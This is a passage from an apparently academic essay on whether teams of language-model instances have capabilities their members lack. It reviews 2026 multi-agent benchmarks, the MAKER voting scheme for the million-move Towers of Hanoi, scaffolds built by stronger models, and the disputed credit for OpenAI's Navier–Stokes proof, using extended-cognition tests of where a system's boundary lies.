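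Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested the comparison that the ladder leaves out, using models from three families. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limits on reasoning tokens, from 100 to 10,000, and asked questions that require several facts in sequence. The single agent matched or beat the teams at every limit except 100 tokens, which is too few for much reasoning. At 1,000 tokens it averaged 41.8%, against 38.8% for debate, the best team design. At 10,000 the gap narrowed to 42.6% against 42.3% for the best team.

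With one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a team that worked in sequence correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, but the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong. The 72 questions alone don't show that the team could do something no single instance could. In nine of them, the single agent had the right answer in its reasoning but failed to give it.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result by noting that an agent's messages derive from its context, so they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. They point out that this explanation also assumes the single agent makes full use of its context. When they replaced 70% of the context with random words or blanks, the sequential team did better than the single agent, perhaps because it filtered the damaged text in stages. The advantage didn't appear when they instead deleted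 70% of the text or added irrelevant sentences.

In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) looked for the component responsible for a team's performance. A program improved the prompts of a single agent and of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, using the same number of model calls to search for better prompts in each case. All roles ran on the same seven-billion-parameter model. On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the team succeeded in 76.9% and the single agent in 75.4%, a difference of two tasks, although the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search had left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. The executor alone had practically all of the team's capability, so it would be misleading to say that no component had it.

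These experiments used small models or models from 2025. Stronger models may coordinate better but may also gain less from it. The results still establish that when every instance could have seen the whole task, a team's win over a single attempt is poor evidence that no component has the capability alone.

### When each instance sees only a part

The premise that no component has the capability alone should be safest when the necessary facts are split among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a test of 65 group decisions with facts split in this way, based on a design from social psychology. In one, four agents choose among three places of refuge. All four are told that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a bad choice. One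 agent is also told that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two are given facts that together count against the tunnel to East Town. North Hill is the right choice, but no agent can work this out from its own facts, and none is told that the others have different ones.

Li and colleagues tested agents running on 15 models. Before discussion, the agents chose correctly only 8% to 22% of the time, so no member had the capability alone. But the groups mostly lacked it too. After discussion they averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact from the start. Showing that no component has a capability alone therefore doesn't show that the whole has it.

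The groups failed because the agents didn't share facts that only they knew. On 18 of the tasks, groups running on GPT-4.1 chose correctly 3.7% of the time. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, this rose to 92.6%. It rose to 80% under a short protocol that required each agent to share one or two relevant facts, give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then summarize the evidence and vote. Telling the agents to share everything helped much less than forcing them to. The gain from discussion also shrank as groups grew, from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one point with seven.

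Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's small model did even worse on a similar task. Debate among five agents scored 18.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while a single instance with all the evidence scored 92.5%. In 94% of cases, at least one agent failed to mention a fact that it alone had.

He and colleagues ran HiddenBench with a more recent model and several ways of exchanging messages. When the four members mostly exchanged conclusions, in a two-round debate, they scored 68.8%, about the same as T(n). When they instead passed on their own facts word for word, they scored 95.9%, 31 points above T(n). A single instance with all the facts and the same budget scored 94.2%. The 1.7-point difference is about one of the 65 tasks, so the team did roughly as well as one informed instance.

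This suggests a limit to what such successes show. No member can make the decision before the exchange, but afterwards a member that has received all the facts can make it alone. The collective contributes by moving information to an instance that can use it, and the instances can be better or worse at this. When He and colleagues trained a smaller model on its groups' own messages, an instance with all the facts decided no better than before (92.6% against 92.7% before training). But on the tasks that such instances could solve, the groups improved by 17.7 points, because the instances had become better at telling each other what they knew. Wilson would presumably call this a capacity that individuals have but show only in groups.

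DocSweep, another of He and colleagues' tests, has 128 questions whose answers are each spread over several documents. Each of four members may take only 12 actions, such as searching or opening a document, so none can read everything relevant. When the members organized themselves, they scored 20%. When the designers assigned three members different shares of the documents and had the fourth combine their findings, the score was 93%, while T(n) was only about 17%.

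That is the largest advantage for a team in any of these comparisons, and it depends on the limit of 12 actions. He and colleagues included a question only if a reader who opened every relevant document could answer it and a single member under the limit got it right in at most one of four attempts. The test's rules therefore guarantee the premise that no member has the capability alone. A single instance with 48 actions, the four members' combined total, might have answered most of the questions, but the comparisons don't include one. The gap between 20% and 93% doesn't depend on that missing comparison, because both teams had the same number of members and the same limit, and only one divided the reading well.

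### Information that the parts carry only jointly

Success rates aren't the only way to ask whether a whole is more than its parts. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for synergy, meaning information about what a group will do next that its members' present states carry only jointly. One of the tests is a whole-minus-parts score. Let Vₜ be some measure of the whole group at time t, and let X₁,ₜ to Xₙ,ₜ be the states of its n members. Mutual information, I(A; B), is the number of bits that knowing A tells us about B. The score is

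S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(Xₙ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)].

The score is how well the present state of the whole predicts its next state, minus the sum of how well each part alone predicts that next state. A positive score indicates that the group's future depends on a combination of its members' states. The score can miss synergy because it subtracts the same information once for each member that carries it. If two members each carry the same bit as the whole, the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

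The two workers whose chemistry and history exams clash if they fall on the same day can get a positive score without ever removing a clash. Suppose each worker picks Monday or Tuesday at random, and in every later round either both exams stay where they are or both move to the other day. Knowing whether the exams clash now is then enough to predict whether they will clash in the next round, which is one bit of information. Knowing the day of only one exam gives no information about this, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A competent pair that always removed any clash by the next round would score 0, because the outcome would always be the same. Synergy in this sense is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a capability.

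Riedl applied the test to the guessing game that Goldstone and colleagues had used with people. Ten instances of GPT-4.1 played without information about the group's size. After each round, the only feedback they received was whether the sum of their guesses was too high or too low. Each instance's state was the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target, and the group's state was the total error.

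Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the plain condition, the instances received only the rules. In the persona condition, each one also received an invented character with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the last condition, the instances had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

When Riedl combined the groups, the score was above its chance level in all three conditions. Only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence comes entirely from the combined tests. The conditions differed in how the members coordinated. Personas gave them more stable differences in behaviour, and the instruction to think about others increased these further. The present guesses of three members together reliably predicted the group's next error only with that instruction,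 and even then they predicted hardly more than the best pair among them.

The results are evidence that a prompt can change how instances depend on each other, but they don't show whether one instance could have found the number alone. The experiment doesn't show a team beating a single agent, and Riedl says it isn't meant to. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor overlap between the members' information predicted success by itself, although groups with both did better. Riedl also warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since very simple systems can have it.

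### Sound components in an incapable whole

Organization can also take a capability away. In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that write their own tools while learning Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. In one system, based on a method called Voyager, a language model had written several skills, small programs that looked for threats or suggested moves. It had also written a script that called the skills in a fixed order and played the first move any of them returned.

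The finished system played 20 games against a program that looks two moves ahead. At move 19 of every game, the system could have won by placing one stone. Each time, it instead blocked one of two points where its opponent could win with one stone, and the opponent then won at the other.

Ban and colleagues traced the error to the way the components combined. The script checked whether the opponent was about to win, and blocked if so, before checking for a win of its own. This order does no harm when only one player is about to win, but another skill, which built up attacking rows, kept leading the game into positions where both players were. When Ban and colleagues removed only that skill, the system won all 20 games. According to the traces, having the script check for its own win first would also have prevented the error.

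The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent games. The order of the checks explains the failure well enough without statistics. The system had seemed to be improving. On 1,756 fixed positions, it chose an acceptable move in 1,076, while a version with only its earliest skills did so in 690.

The components here were programs called by a script, not several instances of a model. The same thing could happen in the timetable system if the scaffold sent the notes to the writer before it had dealt with the last clash report. The workers and the checking program would each do their jobs correctly, but the university would still get a timetable with clashes. The Gomoku system's record depends on its organization as much as an arch's strength depends on the arch's organization, so a property that fails Wimsatt's test for aggregativity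 can be an incapacity just as well as a capability.

### Tasks that make the premise true

The premise that no component has the capability alone is most secure when the task needs information that no single instance can have, for example because it doesn't fit in one context window or because access rules forbid it. If the designer simply chose to divide the information, the premise is true of the instances as they are but usually false of the model, because one instance given all the information tends to do as well as the team or better.

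A deadline can also make the premise true. If the 10,000 agents that worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem had all been busy throughout, a single agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years to do the same work. It might have found the proof eventually, just as a lone navigator can fix a ship's position given enough time. Comparisons that match only the total computation miss this difference because they don't limit the single agent's time.

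The premise may also hold when the components have different abilities. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names two likely sources of a real advantage, models that make different errors and outside programs that can tell good changes from bad ones, though the nine studies don't establish either. A checking program can matter a great deal in long tasks, because an instance that makes one error in a thousand steps will almost never finish a million-step puzzle unless something catches its errors. But a fair test gives the same program to the single instance. If that instance then succeeds, one instance and a checker together have the capability, and the other instances are unnecessary.

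The 2026 results give little reason to believe the premise for tasks that fit into one context and involve no deadline or special tools. The timetable may be such a task. If each of the 9,000 students takes five courses, there are 45,000 enrolments, which would fit into a context of a million tokens. One instance could take them all, propose a timetable, run the checking program and correct the clashes until it had used as much computation as the seven instances do together. If it did as well as they do, the model would have the capability with a much simpler scaffold, although no worker would have it in the current setup.

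## Where the system ends and who supplied its method

If one instance with a checking program can schedule the exams, we still have to ask whether the program is part of the system or a tool outside it. The same question arises about the shared files, the engineer who wrote the scaffold, and anyone who told the instances how to do the task. The boundary matters because almost any system can do almost any task if it includes someone who already knows how.

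### Three tests of parthood

Hutchins places the edge of a cognitive system where the density of interaction falls steeply, so the edge can move. Blomberg describes a sailor who lines up an alidade with a landmark and forms one system with the instrument's scale and hairline. When the sailor turns to the next job, a different system replaces it. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) likewise delimit a cognitive process by how its elements work together, wherever those elements are.

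Blomberg objects that this test splits the navigation team in two at the telephone circuit, although the team is the theory's main example. He compares the test with one from the philosopher John Haugeland. In Haugeland's test, the parts of a component interact richly with each other, while separate components meet at narrow, well-defined interfaces like that circuit.

The timetable system does no better. Suppose its model has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,000 numbers in each layer, so that an instance computes 640,000 numbers for every token it reads. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token the instance sends to another carries at most 17 bits. The steepest drop in information flow is therefore around each instance. The flow doesn't clearly drop around the whole system, because 45,000 enrolments come in from outside, while the notes file lists only 300 exams.

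Mutual manipulability, which David Kaplan applied to extended cognition in 2012, is a test based on causes rather than information flow. Gillett et al. (2022) explain that such a test must prevent "cognitive bloat", in which everything that affects thinking counts as part of it. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* states the test as two conditions. Changing the component must change what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the whole mechanism does must change the component. For a person working with an AI model, one would alter the model's memory and see whether the person reasons differently, then alter the person's goals and see whether the model's outputs change.

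Blood flow to a brain region increases shortly after the region becomes active, but suppressing only this delayed increase wouldn't change the thinking, so the increase fails the first condition. The enrolment lists meet the first condition but fail the second, since no run of the timetable system alters them. The checking program meets both conditions. If an engineer makes it ignore clashes between faculties, the timetable gets worse, and if the system takes on a harder set of exams, the program produces different reports.

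The power supply also meets both conditions. The system stops without it and draws more power for a harder timetable. One could reply that the power supply can only stop or slow the system, whereas changes to the checking program affect which timetable comes out. That distinction seems right, but it isn't part of the test. Krickel argues in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that the test alone can't settle whether cognition extends beyond the brain.

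Smart (2022), in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, points out that we must also decide whose behaviour we are explaining. The checking program is part of the mechanism that produces the finished timetable, but not of the one that produces a worker's first proposal. Finding the parts of a mechanism also does not show that the mechanism is cognitive. Smart notes that Wilson, Adams and Aizawa all seem to accept that digestion could extend beyond the body, but disagree about whether cognition does.

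The remaining test is to remove or weaken a part. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, proposes running an AI system with its full scaffold, a degraded one, and none. In an invented example, two systems both score 80% at retrieving information. One relies on text cached in its context window, and its score falls to 45% when the window shrinks and 20% when it is removed. The other searches a database, and its score falls only to 70% when some entries are corrupt and 65% without the database. Reynolds calls the database a compensation because it adds to an ability the model already has. He calls the cached text a "contortion" because it substitutes for an ability the model lacks. On this proposal, evaluators should score systems with degraded or minimal scaffolds.

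Removing the timetable system's checking program can't settle whether the program is part of the system. Without it, the system leaves clashes between faculties. Reynolds evaluates single agents and so treats their tools as external from the start, and would presumably conclude that the program hides a gap in the model's ability. But removing an essential part of a system would cause the same drop in performance, just as an arch falls without its top stone. A removal test can also miss real parts. If the planner can give a missing worker's faculty to another worker, the system survives the loss, although the missing worker was part of it.

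| Candidate | Density of interaction | Mutual manipulability | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker | A system of its own | Part of the system | Slight, if another worker takes over |
| Checking program | Outside, since it sends only short reports | Part of the system | Clashes between faculties remain |
| Enrolment lists | Inside, since so much data comes from them | Not a part, since no run changes them | Nothing to schedule |
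| The scaffold's engineer | Outside during a run | Not a part of one run, but perhaps of several years' work | None until the scaffold needs changing |

Mutual manipulability gives the most sensible results here, although whether it includes the engineer in the system depends on the period considered. In a single run the engineer does nothing. Over several years, bad timetables lead the engineer to rewrite the prompts, which changes later timetables.

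Rupert's own test looks for mechanisms that contribute together to many kinds of behaviour. It applies only to a subject with a reasonably wide repertoire (Rupert 2019, *What Is a Cognitive System?*), so it does not apply to the timetable system, which does one thing.

### A million moves without an error

Who supplied the method is easiest to study in a system whose prompts are public. The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which the leading reasoning models of the time usually managed five or six disks but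 almost always failed with more. The paper's own system, MAKER, made every move for 20 disks correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets s moves in a row right with probability pˢ. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it solves the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks about 36% of the time. With 20 disks, its chance is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. To have an even chance with 20 disks, it would have to average no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves.

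MAKER gives each move to fresh instances and has them vote. New instances keep answering until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, in which right and wrong votes change places. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such pair, the right answer wins with probability

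P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the whole solution is correct with probability Pˢ. With p at 99.9%, a small lead is enough.

| Lead required (k) | Errors per move after voting | Chance of solving 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single answer) | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. With a lead of eight, even a model that got one move in ten wrong would solve the whole puzzle about 98% of the time.

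The arithmetic depends on dividing the work very finely. If each instance had to make 10,000 moves, it would almost never get all of them right, and the expected cost of reaching agreement would be more than 10,000 times as high. Short tasks also keep the context short. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the choice as a trade-off, in which a fresh instance is better once the accuracy lost to a long context exceeds the loss from handing over the work. In this puzzle the handover loses almost nothing, because the next instance needs only the last move and the position of the disks.

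The calculation assumes that instances voting on the same move err independently and that all moves are about equally difficult. Meyerson and colleagues state these assumptions and provide some evidence for them. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong in both runs. In the full puzzle, however, when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts. Discarding such answers reduced these shared errors. One move still took 18 votes, for no obvious reason.

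Voting can't correct an error that most instances share. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer on one move 60% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins only 23% of the time, and with a required lead of ten, less than 2%. A single move like this would ruin the whole solution. Anchan and Sen similarly conclude that extra votes stop helping when copies of a model share the remaining errors.

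### Planning and carrying out a plan

MAKER's prompt contains the rules, a solved example with three disks, and a complete method. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the instance should move that disk one peg clockwise. If it did, the instance should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. With two disks, the small disk goes to the second peg, then the large disk to the third, then the small disk to the third. Because the last move determines the next one, no instance has to look ahead. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could also solve the puzzle, but they gave the models no tools because they wanted to know how long a chain of steps language models can manage.

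The system therefore carries out a plan that it didn't make. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to study what they call execution separately from insight. They add that models most often suggest this same method when the prompt doesn't include one. GPT-4.1 mini might therefore have been able to supply it, but the million-move run doesn't show that. *LEAD* (2026) also tests one-move-at-a-time prompting, on the Towers of Hanoi and on a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, and its example prompts also include solution strategies.

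Running the puzzle with 21 disks and the same prompt would test whether the system plans or only executes the method it was given. That method works only for an even number of disks, so instances that followed it perfectly would build the entire stack on the second peg, which is the wrong one. A system that planned would move the smallest disk in the opposite direction. Voting wouldn't correct the error, because instances that followed the method would all agree.

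By mutual manipulability, the written method resembles the enrolment lists. Changing it would change the moves, but nothing that happens during a run changes it. If we leave it out of the system, MAKER has the capability to follow a simple rule a million times without error. If we include it, the system can solve the puzzle. Both statements are true in the outcome sense, and the second is also true of a short program that contains the rule. (The navigation team didn't invent the fix cycle either, but its members could change their procedure when equipment failed.)

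Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the instances choose the subtasks themselves, which is at least a modest kind of planning. Some instances propose ways of splitting a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the pieces and combine the answers. With enough votes, this version solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test, and 95% of those with six digits. But the designers still fixed the routine of splitting, voting and combining, and long multiplication is a familiar task for a language model.

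### Scaffolds written by a stronger model

A stronger model can also supply the method. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various "builder" models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4 mini, without changing its weights. The tests had 3,900 questions about what characters believe and want, and many of the answers depend on whether a character noticed a change. The builders could practise on 195 sample questions with answers but never saw the rest.

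GPT-5.4 mini averaged 48.8% without a scaffold. Over 57 runs with different scaffolds it averaged 76.3%, and with the best one, which GPT-5.5 wrote, it reached 91.2%. Qian and colleagues describe this as a transfer of capability from the strong model to the weak one. But they also report that in the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4 mini. In a run with a scaffold by Claude Opus 4.7, code or rules answered nearly all of them, and the score was still 87.9%.

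In that last case, a useful test is to remove GPT-5.4 mini. The score would hardly change, so it is not in any sense a capability of GPT-5.4 mini. It is a capability of the program, and the ability to write such a program belongs to Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 mini did not learn the method, and without the scaffold it would score 48.8% again.

In other results, the weaker model deserves more credit. Rules and code answered about 94% of the questions on the most predictable of the four tests, but only about 36% on the test that involves several people's goals and beliefs about each other. For the remaining questions, the scaffold organized the question and required a particular answer format, and the model answered. Qian and colleagues think that scaffolds mainly recover ability that the model has but doesn't use reliably. This is plausible when the scaffold only stops the model from giving its answer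 in the wrong format, but it can't explain the answers that came from rules and code.

They also had GPT-5.4 mini write scaffolds for itself, which raised its score by 22 points in one coding environment and 17 in another. This is better evidence that the weaker model had the capability, since only the environment and the sample questions came from outside. Scaffolds from other builders added 27 and 31 points on average in the same environments. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison in which a human expert's way of dividing the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task where automatically designed teams failed.

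Whether the builder is part of the system depends on which activity we are explaining. While writing the scaffold, the builder reads the weaker model's mistakes and revises the scaffold in response, so each affects the other. The builder has no further role once the test begins, so it is part of the system that develops the scaffold but not of the system that answers the questions.

### The Navier–Stokes agents

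OpenAI's staff say they had no finished method for the Navier–Stokes problem to put in the prompt, but their account describes a good deal of human direction. On 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, they set agents to work on all the open ones. The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their group. Staff gave the groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some asking for a proof that smooth flows stay smooth and others for a disproof.

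They also assigned some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that these equations can also produce unbounded speeds. OpenAI reports that staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. During the effort, they switched the agents to a version of the model with more training. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group for new prompts. The group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof had received this guidance. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's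 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

By the density test, the 10,000 agents are probably not a single system. They wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If a message averaged 1,000 tokens, messages made up about 2% of what the agents wrote. Most of the output would then have gone back into the context of the agent that wrote it. OpenAI doesn't say how the messages were distributed, so smaller clusters of agents may have exchanged much more.

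Mutual manipulability gives a wider boundary. The staff's decisions changed what the agents worked on, and the agents' results, especially the Euler solution, changed what the staff decided. Codex also meets both conditions, since it worked from the groups' ideas and its summaries shaped their later prompts. The staff were therefore part of the system if we want to explain how the effort got from a list of open problems to a proof, but not if we ask only how the last group got from its final prompt to the proof. The usual description, 10,000 agents in 88 hours, mixes these two systems. The 10,000 agents are the group that finished the proof, but the 88 hours began when staff launched the first agents and include the time in which people redirected the search.

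Nobody can yet apply the removal test, because OpenAI describes no comparison runs that left out the Euler solution or the shared ideas, or that used fewer agents. Such runs would be expensive, since Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the millions of dollars.

The dispute over credit concerns where the method came from. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof follows a method similar to one that mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were using. The method exploits an outside force that the official problem statement allows, an approach that Scientific American traces to two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the method after learning of the pair's progress. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its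 agents saw the pair's work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Even if Buckmaster is right, the mathematicians weren't components of the system, because the agents' work had no effect on theirs during the run. But whether he is right affects what the agents showed they could do. They may have devised the approach, or worked out a complete proof from an existing one. The second would still be far more than MAKER did, because a general approach is very different from a rule that determines every step. The Euler result is better evidence that the agents can find their own approach. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model solved that problem by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge, and its solution uses no outside force.

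OpenAI has published the proof and its Lean version, but its account of the work leaves out the prompts, the agents' messages and Codex's summaries. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts. Without them, readers can't tell whether the guidance pointed the last group towards a promising area or already contained the decisive idea. OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, the mathematical ideas in those prompts came from the agents, and the staff and Codex chose which ones to pass on. Choosing which ideas to pursue is a large part of planning a proof, so even on OpenAI's account, the agents that finished the proof did only some of the planning.
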